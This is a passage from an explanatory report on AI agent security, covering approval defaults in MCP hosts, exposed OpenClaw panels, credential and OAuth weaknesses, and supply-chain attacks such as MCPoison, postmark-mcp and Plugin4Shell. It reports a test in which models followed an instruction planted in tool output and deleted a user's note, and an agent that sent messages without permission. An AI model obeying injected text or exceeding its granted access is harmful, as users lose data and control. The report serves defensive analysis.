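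The harness adds permission rules, but these apply only to requests that pass through it. Once Nora allows a script to start, the script can open files and network connections directly. The model may not detect this either, because it receives the script's output but not its source code, as Li and colleagues point out.

A remote MCP server can't open Nora's files, but it can use whatever the agent sends it and do whatever her account with that service permits.

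ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until it shut them down in April 2024, were more restricted than skills. They ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations listed in a manifest, and had to pass a review before publication. Li and colleagues use plugins as the benchmark for judging later designs, but they also report that few developers and users adopted them, partly because a manifest could not express a procedure with many steps. Skills can express almost any procedure in plain language, which helps explain why they spread so quickly but also makes their access hard to limit in advance.

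The same skill can also receive different privileges depending on where it runs. On Anthropic's API it runs in a sandbox, but in Claude Code it runs with the user's full local privileges unless someone turns on the isolation modes that Anthropic has since added.

### Default approval settings in 41 MCP hosts

A newly installed harness comes with default settings, such as whether the agent asks before it deletes something. If Nora never changes that setting, the vendor has made this setup decision for her and for everyone else who keeps the default.

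*When Neither Side Confirms* examines 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 applications and 16 SDKs. For each host, an AI coding agent read the source code at a fixed version and traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation, or in the simplest documented use of an SDK. A second agent, from a different vendor, repeated the work for 20 hosts and found the same outcome for each. The researchers then ran seven hosts against a test server whose tool deletes a note. The live results matched the findings from the source code, except for one feature missing from the release of opencode they ran.

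| Default for an ordinary tool call | Applications | SDKs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host prompts the user | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Depends on how the tool is labelled (Codex CLI) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A language model decides (Qwen Code) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Besides VS Code and Gemini CLI, the hosts that prompt for approval are Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI. A few have exceptions. VS Code, for example, skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only. The 16 applications with no approval step include Cline, Goose, n8n and OpenHands.

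The total of 32 somewhat overstates the problem for an ordinary user because it includes SDKs, which are sets of parts for developers, who can add an approval step to whatever they build. Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option, switched off by default, five more have a general hook that developers could use for approval, and four have neither. For someone in Nora's position, 16 of 25 applications is the better figure.

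An MCP server can also request confirmation itself, by sending a question that the host passes on to the user, but this seldom helps. From a sample of servers in the official registry, the researchers estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Some server authors leave it out because they expect the host to handle it. One server in the registry requests confirmation before dropping a database, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. By default, Cline can't relay it and doesn't show a prompt of its own, so the server drops the database without the user being asked.

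When the researchers paired the sampled destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. The figure would have been 47.4% (25 × 60.7% / 32) if those seven had added no pairs without enforced approval, so they almost always ask for approval or refuse. However, the researchers took the closed-source defaults from documentation and couldn't check them in code. The percentages also count possible combinations, so they are weak evidence of how many deletions happen in practice.

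A missing prompt does harm only if the model attempts something it shouldn't. To test this, the researchers had a tool return a list of notes with a planted instruction to delete one that the user wanted to keep. Across four SDKs, four low-cost models deleted it in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. Where the server relied only on a label marking the tool as destructive, all 180 attempts succeeded. Some servers instead required a confirmation flag in the call, but the model can set that flag itself. Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded. A more capable model might attempt the deletion less often, but these defaults would not stop it if it did.

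Vendors could close most of the gap by changing the default. If every host prompted for any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall to 5.4%. This would also produce many unnecessary prompts. For tools that looked destructive but were harmless, the 25 applications would ask the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, so some of the benefit would probably be lost in practice. The labels also come from the server's author, and the study assumed that servers were honest.

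### Exposed OpenClaw control panels

OpenClaw has a control program, the gateway, which its owner can manage through a web page. Anyone who can log in to that page can direct the agent. Some default settings determine who can reach the gateway, and others determine what the agent may do without asking. Reports of exposed web pages mostly concern the settings that determine who can reach the gateway.

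Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of reachable panels grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, reaching 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Most of them still required a token before a visitor could do anything. Censys also found that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default and that its documentation recommended a secure tunnel for remote access, which suggests that the owners had made the panels public themselves.

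SecurityScorecard, a security firm, blamed the product, claiming that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default, according to Techzine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the firm counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses in February. Both accounts could be partly right. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as it stood in October, the gateway accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer but listens on every interface in a container, a self-contained package often used on servers. OpenClaw's *Security* calls this a deliberate exception. It is unclear whether containers already behaved this way in February.

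"User misconfiguration" is therefore only part of the explanation. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agents by design that uses OpenClaw as its case study, lists container misconfiguration, cloud deployment and explicit user choice as causes. In the container case, the vendor chose the wide setting and the user connected the container to the internet.

The published counts don't form a trend. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances when it searched by page title and 40,214 when it searched by the site's icon, though the number was also growing during the search. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a sharp fall since February, yet its count of 63,070 live instances on 31 March is higher than either SecurityScorecard figure. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 around the same time. The 63,070 figure is easier to trust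 because each of those hosts had answered a probe that day, but neither account explains the eightfold difference.

The table gives the defaults according to OpenClaw's documentation from May to October 2026.

| Setting | Product default | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the gateway on an ordinary computer | Local connections only | Opening it to a network |
| Reach of the gateway in a container | All interfaces | How the container connects to the outside |
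| Login | Required, with a token created during setup | Keeping the token secret |
| Commands on the user's machine | Run without a prompt | Turning prompts on |
| Sandbox | Off | Turning it on |

It is now harder to expose OpenClaw without a login by accident. The gateway won't start on a network if no login is configured. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, version 2.0, released in August, also stops a network installation that lacks authentication before making any changes. The March counts predate that release, so they don't show how many panels are exposed now. Exposure of AI tools in general was still rising in the summer. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* puts the total at more than 294,000 internet addresses, a figure that includes many products besides OpenClaw.

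The last two rows of the table have not changed. TechSpot notes that sandboxing is still off by default in version 2.0, although the release added a way to restrict file access to a workspace. OpenClaw describes unprompted commands as "intentional UX" for an assistant with one trusted operator. The same guidance advises people to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, so anyone who follows this advice has to tighten the defaults first. Few people are likely to do that on the first day. OpenClaw says in its version 2.0 announcement that it cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of initial setup so that people would reach a first conversation sooner.

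Many user complaints also concern privileges. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses described in security reports about OpenClaw. Access problems, such as permissive defaults and agents that exceeded their permissions, made up 35.3% of the total, about twice the share for injection (16.7%). One person connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. People report what they notice, so these shares don't measure how often each problem causes harm.

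### Sandboxes, narrow scopes and managed settings

Soldani (2026) argues in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that people lose control of agents mainly because they confuse instructions with enforcement. A line in CLAUDE.md telling the agent to stay out of a folder is only a preference. A permission rule makes the harness block access, and a sandbox makes the operating system block it. The handbook offers no data on how often this confusion causes trouble, but the distinction is sound. It matters for the note-formatting skill because even a careful instruction would leave all four excess actions possible.

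A sandbox limited to the notes folder, with no network access, would remove nearly all of the excess privileges. The skill's script could still run commands, but they could reach only the notes. The sandbox would work even if the model had been tricked, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

A sandbox causes more trouble for a coding agent, because installing packages requires the network and a test suite may need a database outside the project folder. Nora would learn what to permit mostly by watching things fail, and after a few failures she might well turn the sandbox off. Li and colleagues identify a deeper problem. A skill doesn't have to declare what it needs, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox permits too much or too little. A sandbox on the laptop also doesn't control what an agent does with an account it is allowed to use. It probably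 would not have stopped the unwanted Discord messages, because the user had connected Discord on purpose.

For connected accounts, the remedy is to grant less access from the start. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, recommends limiting an agent to what is strictly necessary. It discusses a rule against giving an agent all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions in an email can steal the inbox only if the agent has all three. An owner could avoid this combination by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients.

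Many people want an email agent so that it can deal with strangers, which this rule would prevent. OpenClaw's suggested hardened configuration also gives up useful functions, since it keeps messaging but blocks the tools for files, commands and automation. An alternative is to grant each permission when a task requires it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question because it fits badly with recurring jobs. An agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would need a new grant each time, and its owner would soon approve it without paying attention.

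Organisations can also make these decisions centrally. Managed policy is the only one of the controls Soldani compares that a user cannot unset. A company could use it to require the sandbox, restrict plugins to an approved list and fix the permission mode for each group of staff. Someone has to maintain the list and handle exceptions for people whose work doesn't fit it. If exceptions take a week, some of those people may move to a tool the company doesn't manage. Nora's employer has no such policy, so she has only controls she can switch off.

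### Who should limit an agent's access

The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a shared responsibility. Developers, who build the underlying models, should train them to resist injected instructions and help others add safeguards. Deployers, who offer an agent to users, should provide the sandbox, apply least privilege, monitor for odd behaviour and keep logs. Users choose the agent's tasks and permissions, and granting more permissions increases the possible damage.

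This works well for a bank that offers an agent to its customers. It is harder to apply to Nora's laptop, where Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness, and Nora installs them herself. Nobody here is clearly the deployer, so the duties the brief gives to deployers could easily go undone.

The brief describes tool and harness providers as a separate group but gives them no duties in that list. This is a serious omission, even though a later passage calls the harness a natural place for enforcement, because the host's default determined most outcomes in the 41-host study. On hosts without an approval step, servers prompted the user in only 3.3% of pairs.

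The Frontier Model Forum also holds that guidance should match the layers each party directly controls. By that standard, a harness vendor is responsible for a default that lets the agent run commands without asking, and Nora is responsible for the folders and accounts she adds later. Responsibility for an exposed panel in OpenClaw's containers is harder to assign, because the panel ends up on the internet only after the vendor and the user have each made a choice that looked reasonable on its own.

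## The credentials an agent receives at setup

If someone steals a copy of Nora's issue-tracker key, the key's permissions and expiry date determine what the thief can do with it and for how long. A sandbox on her laptop can't limit how the key is used elsewhere. Whoever sets up an agent chooses those permissions and that expiry date, often just by copying the example in a setup guide.

### Keys, grants and tokens

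The API key in Nora's MCP server configuration is static, meaning it stays the same until it expires or somebody revokes it. Supplying it through an environment variable instead would have changed where the key is stored, but a thief could still do the same things with it.

With OAuth, Nora would sign in on the tracker's own website and approve a list of permissions, called scopes. The application would then receive an access token to send with each request, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving her again. Even if each access token expires after an hour, the permission she granted may last for years.

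Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out OAuth rules for remote servers and specifies that local servers, which communicate directly with the harness, should take credentials from their environment. Authorization is optional for both.

| Form | Scope | Lifetime | Where it sits | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key in a configuration file | Whatever the service attached to the key, often a whole account | Until it expires or someone revokes it | A plain-text file and every copy of that file | At the service; every program that uses the key then needs a new one |
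| API key in an environment variable | The same | The same | The running program, and often a file that sets the variable | The same |
| OAuth grant | The scopes the user approved | Until it expires or someone withdraws it | Refresh token in the application's storage, which may be on a vendor's servers | At the service, without a password change; the vendor may be able to do it for all customers |
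| Short-lived access token | At most the scopes of the grant | Minutes or hours | The application's memory or storage | Expires by itself, but may be hard to cancel early |

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists several ways credentials in a plain-text file can reach an attacker: malware that checks predictable locations, flaws in unrelated software that let outsiders read files, other users of a shared machine, and backups that copy the file to the cloud.

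Keys stored in environment variables can still leak. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) found MCP servers that printed keys from their environment to the screen or to a log. It also counts any key that a server puts in an outgoing request as a leak. That seems too strict, since a program has to send a key to the service that issued it, and only sending it elsewhere is dangerous. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a tool that returns all of a machine's environment variables. The catalogue recommends a secret manager, a service that encrypts stored credentials and releases them when a program needs them.

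### Secrets in public configuration files

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files during 2025. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. These files accounted for a small part of the 28.65 million new secrets it found on public GitHub that year.

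The count of 2,117 is a minimum because a scanner can test a key for a well-known service by sending a harmless request, but it can't test a password for a database behind a company firewall. The count shows that the secrets were exposed, but not that anyone misused them.

According to the web summary of GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases made up another 14%. A connection string typically includes the username and password, so it may give a stranger direct access to a company's data.

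GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often show the key inside the configuration file or in the command that starts the server. Someone who follows such a guide and then commits the file to share it with the team also puts the key into version control. Deleting the line later doesn't help much, because the project's history still contains it.

People are also slow to revoke keys. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Revoking a key disables every copy, but it also breaks every program that uses a copy, and there may be many of these programs. When GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Most of those machines were automated build systems, so the number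 might differ on a personal laptop.

### How remote MCP servers authenticate

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best current survey. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected systems, and sent each an opening MCP message. Of these, 7,973 answered as live servers. The researchers checked a random 100 by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

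| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The survey leaves out local servers like Nora's and anything inside a company network. It may also count some deployments more than once, because it treats each combination of network address and port as a separate server. When Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as redundant.

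Most of the unauthenticated servers inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was an internal customer database that would give more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses, to anyone who connected. The 40.55% figure is good evidence that operators often omit authentication, but it greatly overstates the share of valuable systems that are open.

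Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. This result may not hold for OAuth servers in general. The 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers, and the researchers chose them partly because they let clients register automatically. Flaws in automatic registration were the most common kind, affecting 96.6% of the sample, and a server without that feature can't have them.

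A smaller and newer survey, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend. Some of the 380 servers used static tokens, so not all of them lacked authentication, but many of the static tokens the survey documented were empty or easy to guess. More worryingly, it found that 687 tools in a pool of 640 servers offered to run shell commands for anyone who connected, without a credential.

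### OAuth consent and the confused deputy

An OAuth connection to an MCP server involves the user, the client in the harness, the MCP server and an authorization server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that the authorization server issues tokens and the MCP server validates them. When Nora connects to a remote server, her client opens a browser page where she signs in and approves the scopes. The authorization server then sends a one-time code to the client's return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. If the code goes to the wrong address, whoever receives it may be able to get into the account.

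An MCP server can specify the required scopes. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server lists. The reasoning in the Model Context Protocol guidance is that the user and the authorization server can judge which scopes are appropriate. This is optimistic because few people read approval prompts, so users will probably approve every scope listed. The client can request more scopes during later tasks, and it should include the old ones each time to avoid losing them. Each approval is a new setup event, and the set of granted scopes tends to grow.

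Some MCP servers also connect to another service on the user's behalf. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that 81 did this. Suppose Nora uses a server that connects to her cloud drive and identifies itself to the drive as the same application for all its users and clients. She approves it once, and the drive records her approval in a browser cookie.

An attacker can now exploit the confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and persuades Nora to open a link that starts a sign-in for that client. The drive skips its consent screen because she has already approved the MCP server. The server then sends an authorization code to the attacker without checking that Nora has approved the new client. MCP now requires such servers to keep a list of the clients each user has approved.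 For a new client, they must show their own consent page with the client's name, the requested scopes and the return address.

In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token that another service issued for a different purpose and forwards it unchanged to a third service, without checking whom the token is for. If the receiving service assumes that the MCP server has validated the token, neither of them checks it. The receiving service's logs may also attribute the requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids token passthrough. It requires a server to reject tokens that weren't issued for it and to obtain a separate token for any service it calls.

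### The July 2026 revision of MCP

MCP's first version, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Zhou and colleagues recount that the protocol added OAuth rules in March 2025 and the check on a token's intended recipient in June. The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how clients register and how they keep authorization servers apart (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Registration is awkward for MCP because there are so many clients and servers. Parecki (2025) explains that developers traditionally register an application by hand on a service's website, which works well when there is one central service. MCP first addressed this problem with Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client requests an identity automatically. The July revision deprecates this method but keeps it available for older systems. Under the protocol's new policy, at least twelve months must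 pass before it is removed.

The preferred replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client's identity is a web address that holds a short file with its name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file and must check that it lists the return address in the request, so an attacker can't simply claim to be somebody else's web application and have the authorization code sent elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (2025) had already recommended this method in November 2025.

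It works less well for programs on a laptop, which usually receive the code at a local address. The document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program could present the genuine client's document, and Nora would see that client's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must show the host name of the return address and should add a warning when it is local, but the warning will mean little to most people.

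The revision also tightened two rules about authorization servers. A client must store its registered credentials under the name of the server that issued them and never use them with any other server. When a sign-in response includes its issuer's name, the client must compare that name with the one it recorded at the start. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. But servers "should" include their name and aren't required to, so the check can't protect a user whose server leaves it out.

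Authorization is still optional, so a server with no authentication can comply with the new revision. The move away from automatic registration will also take time, since 46% of the OAuth servers in Zhou and colleagues' survey advertised support for it.

### Smithery's hosted servers

Smithery is a registry that also hosts MCP servers, so users don't have to run them themselves. In June 2025, GitGuardian discovered that anyone who submitted a server could choose which folder Smithery would build it from, and that Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the submitted project. By choosing a folder outside the project, GitGuardian could read files on the build machine, including a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the servers.

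Smithery needed that token only to store server images, but Fly.io used the same type of credential for storing images and controlling machines, and this token allowed both. Anyone holding it could run commands on any of more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one server and found a user's API key for a search service in a request. It concluded that an attacker could have collected thousands of customers' keys in the same way. That inference is reasonable, but GitGuardian demonstrated the theft on only one server.

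GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. An attacker who had stolen customers' keys would have been harder to shut out, because most of the servers used static keys and Smithery could not revoke keys that its customers had obtained from other companies. Each customer would have had to learn of the theft and replace every key they had entered, including any entered months earlier.

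### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, lets them connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Approving a connection gave a third party a lasting credential, as setting up an agent can. In the 2025 breach of these integrations, an attacker stole such credentials. The attacker did not compromise an agent's installation, and customers were not given a fake chatbot or tricked into approving the connection.

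According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were there or how the attacker reached them.

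*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens against Salesforce customers from at least 8 to 18 August and searched the stolen data for further credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were at risk, so the narrow grants protected the other accounts in those companies.

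Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected customers, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. It learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the connection.

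Checking where requests came from might have prevented the theft. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of network addresses, and the attacker used others. If a customer's Salesforce account had accepted the Drift token only from the known addresses, the stolen copy would not have worked from anywhere else. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

The response also shows a practical advantage of OAuth. Salesloft centrally revoked all its customers' affected OAuth tokens, whereas customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in those services. OAuth didn't prevent the theft, and the central revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse, but it didn't depend on hundreds of administrators reading a notice.

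### Short-lived tokens, brokers and separate identities

MCP recommends short-lived access tokens and requires authorization servers to keep replacing refresh tokens for clients that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a laptop. This would greatly reduce the harm from forgotten credentials. A short-lived access token leaked in a log or public repository stops working within hours, while many of the keys GitGuardian found in 2022 still work.

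Short token lifetimes help much less when an attacker already controls the agent, because the agent can do anything the token's scopes allow until it expires. A 15-minute token would have lasted long enough to copy Cloudflare's support cases four times. Expiry might have interrupted the attacker's days of exploration before the copying, but the Drift attacker had also stolen refresh tokens and could presumably have obtained new access tokens. Expiry also doesn't recover copied records or unsend messages, and any new keys the token was used to create may remain valid.

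A credential broker keeps the long-lived secret away from the agent by either issuing short-lived tokens or making the request itself and returning the result. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* favours a related arrangement, in which the client refers to a token in a secure vault, because this reduces exposure and makes the token's use easier to trace. A broker that makes the requests itself would defeat a malicious skill that searches Nora's files for keys. However, a compromised agent could still ask the broker to delete every ticket, and the request would look genuine. To prevent this, the broker needs rules about actions, such as refusing deletions or requiring a person's approval for large exports.

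A shared broker is also the kind of target that attackers found in Drift. Smithery and Salesloft each handled credentials for many customers, and one failure at each exposed many of them. An organisation that moves its keys from fifty laptops to one broker can revoke them more easily, but it must protect the broker much better than it protected any of the laptops.

Separate identities for each agent mainly help after something has gone wrong. If Nora's coding agent and her email agent use different accounts, she can see in the logs which one acted and cut off one without stopping the other. MCP's guidance warns that revoking a single broad token disrupts everything that depends on it, which gives people a reason to delay revoking it. A Client ID Metadata Document doesn't provide this separation, because it identifies an application and every copy of that application can share it.

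Organisations may also want to control these connections themselves. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access, an addition to MCP that shifts authorization from the individual to the organisation. An employer could then end an agent's access when its owner leaves. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has an interest in this approach, but the need is real, because if Nora resigned, her team might not know that her tracker key existed.

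Nora can get some of these benefits without a broker or a new standard. If the tracker allows it, she can create a key for this agent alone that expires after three months. The key would let the agent read and comment on tickets but not delete them. An attacker who took over the agent could still copy every ticket the key can read. When the key expires, Nora will have to decide again whether the agent needs it.

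## What happens to an approval when the software changes

Nora's approval of an add-on has no expiry date, unlike a three-month key, but the add-on's code may change the next morning. What her harness recorded when she clicked "yes" determines whether it prompts her again.

### What an approval can cover

Suppose Nora adds ledger-sync, an invented MCP server published by a one-person company called Tallis. It copies invoices into the team's accounting service. The entry in the project's configuration gives the server a name and a command, which runs a short start-up script in the project folder. The script launches version 2.3 of the package. Nora reads everything, finds nothing wrong and approves. The harness could tie her approval to any of five things.

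| The approval covers | Later changes that pass without a new question | Changes that lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| The name "ledger-sync" | A different command, package or publisher under the same name | A new name |
| The publisher, Tallis | Any new release from Tallis's account, whoever controls the account by then | A release from another account |
| The command | Edits to the start-up script, including one that launches a newer release | A different program or option in the command |
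| The version, 2.3 | Different code under the label 2.3 | Version 2.4 |
| The exact content of every file | Anything the program fetches from elsewhere while it runs | Any edit, even a corrected spelling |

Tying an approval to a name is the weakest choice, especially for skills. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that skill names have no namespaces, so nothing reserves a name for one author, and a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one. Tying the approval to the exact content is the strongest choice, but Nora would have to approve the software again every time Tallis tidied a help page.

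If ledger-sync were a remote server, the harness could not record its content. The harness could compare the server's tool descriptions with the earlier ones, but Tallis could replace the server's program without changing the descriptions.

### MCPoison: the same name with a new command

Until July 2025, Cursor tied approval of a project's MCP server to the name of its configuration entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for Check Point Research, that anyone who could edit an approved entry could replace its command, and Cursor would run the new one without another approval prompt. They called the flaw MCPoison. In their demonstration, a user approved a harmless entry, the researchers replaced its command with one that gave them remote access, and the new command ran every time the user opened the project.

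According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could edit the file in a shared repository or on the victim's own machine. The shared repository is the more serious route, because someone who can already change files on Nora's laptop has easier ways to do harm. An attacker who stole a colleague's account could change ledger-sync's command for the whole team.

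Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now required fresh approval. Tenable found no sign that attackers had used the flaw before its disclosure.

This fix checks the configuration strictly, but a configuration may only name the code that runs. In Check Point's demonstration, the malicious entry ran a separate script file. Let c be the text of an entry, s the script it names, and H a hash function. A harness that stores only H(c) can't detect that an attacker has rewritten s, because c hasn't changed. To detect the rewrite, it would have to store something like H(c, H(s)). Even that isn't enough for ledger-sync, whose script launches a package with its own dependencies, so the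 record would need to cover the package and those dependencies as well. Charikov and colleagues report testing changes to the configuration, but not a change to the script alone.

### postmark-mcp: the same publisher with a new version

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In 2025 a developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp that let agents send email through Postmark. Koi, whose monitoring flagged the package, reports that fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that release to 17 September 2025.

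An approval tied to the publisher would have carried over to the malicious version because the publisher was the same. An approval of a command that fetched the newest release would have carried over too. A pin, meaning a record of the exact version somebody had reviewed, would have kept users on 1.0.15.

Postmark says that it had never published its MCP server on npm and that the package impersonated it, so checking the publisher would have given users a reason not to install any version. Postmark says the developer deliberately planned to build trust over fifteen versions, while Koi thinks the developer's motive can't be known. Either way, even users who carefully reviewed version 1.0.15 would have found only code that sent email.

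Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi guesses 3,000 to 15,000 a day from about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That looks high, because ThaiCERT counted just over 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm, so downloads can't have continued at 1,500 a week for long. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept sending emails to the developer.

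Attackers used the same kind of patience on a larger scale in 2026. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. The attackers copied real skills under lookalike names, waited for people to install the copies, and then made the copies steal credentials. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installs, which counts downloads rather than victims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they identified, but according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, people who had already installed one had to delete it by hand.

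### SkillJacking: the same address with a new owner

In practice, a harness identifies Tallis only by an address, such as a GitHub account or repository, and that address can pass to someone else. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) describes one way this happens. After an owner renames an account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository there. GitHub prevents this by permanently retiring some combinations of owner and repository name, but only for repositories above a certain level of use, because retiring every old name would inconvenience honest users. A small project like ledger-sync might well fall below that level.

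*Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by AIR Security, sums up the company's earlier SkillJacking research in one sentence. It describes 925 skills that "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR doesn't identify the hijacker there, so the sentence could describe criminal attacks or the company's own demonstration.

"Hijacked" seems more likely to refer to a demonstration by AIR than to takeovers by other people. AIR introduces the finding as something it "showed", and places it in a series that began with its own experiment. In that experiment, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR published a fake skill for building web pages and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. AIR now writes that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents" this way, although The Hacker News (2026)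 reports that the skill only collected the user's email address. If AIR describes a harmless test in those terms, "hijacked" may well describe another harmless test. But AIR's wording could also refer to takeovers by other people, so the 925 skills are good evidence that repositories can change hands, but not of how often attackers have taken one.

Either way, the approval, the name and the address stay the same, and nothing checks whether the person behind the address is still the one whose work the user chose to trust.

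### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Pinning a plugin to an exact state of its code should protect users from a malicious update and from a new owner. Git, the most common version control program, identifies each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. A reviewer examines one commit, the marketplace lists its hash beside the plugin's name, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit.

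On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that the code they installed matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the same commit. A commit hash identifies exact content, but without this check it gave no more protection than a version label.

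The attacker needed control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: a plugin's author turns dishonest, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. Sakis (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that an agent with automatic updates turned on would then fetch the malicious code without the user doing anything.

AIR's complaint that "doing the right thing does not protect you" is fair. If Nora's employer had reviewed ledger-sync as a plugin and pinned the commit it had read, neither the reviewer nor the marketplace would have made a mistake. The marketplace could narrow the attack by restricting where plugins came from, but it couldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent itself has to compare the pin with the installed code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as a single line that compares the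 two and stops the installation if they differ.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed a good deal.

| Agent | Fix | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
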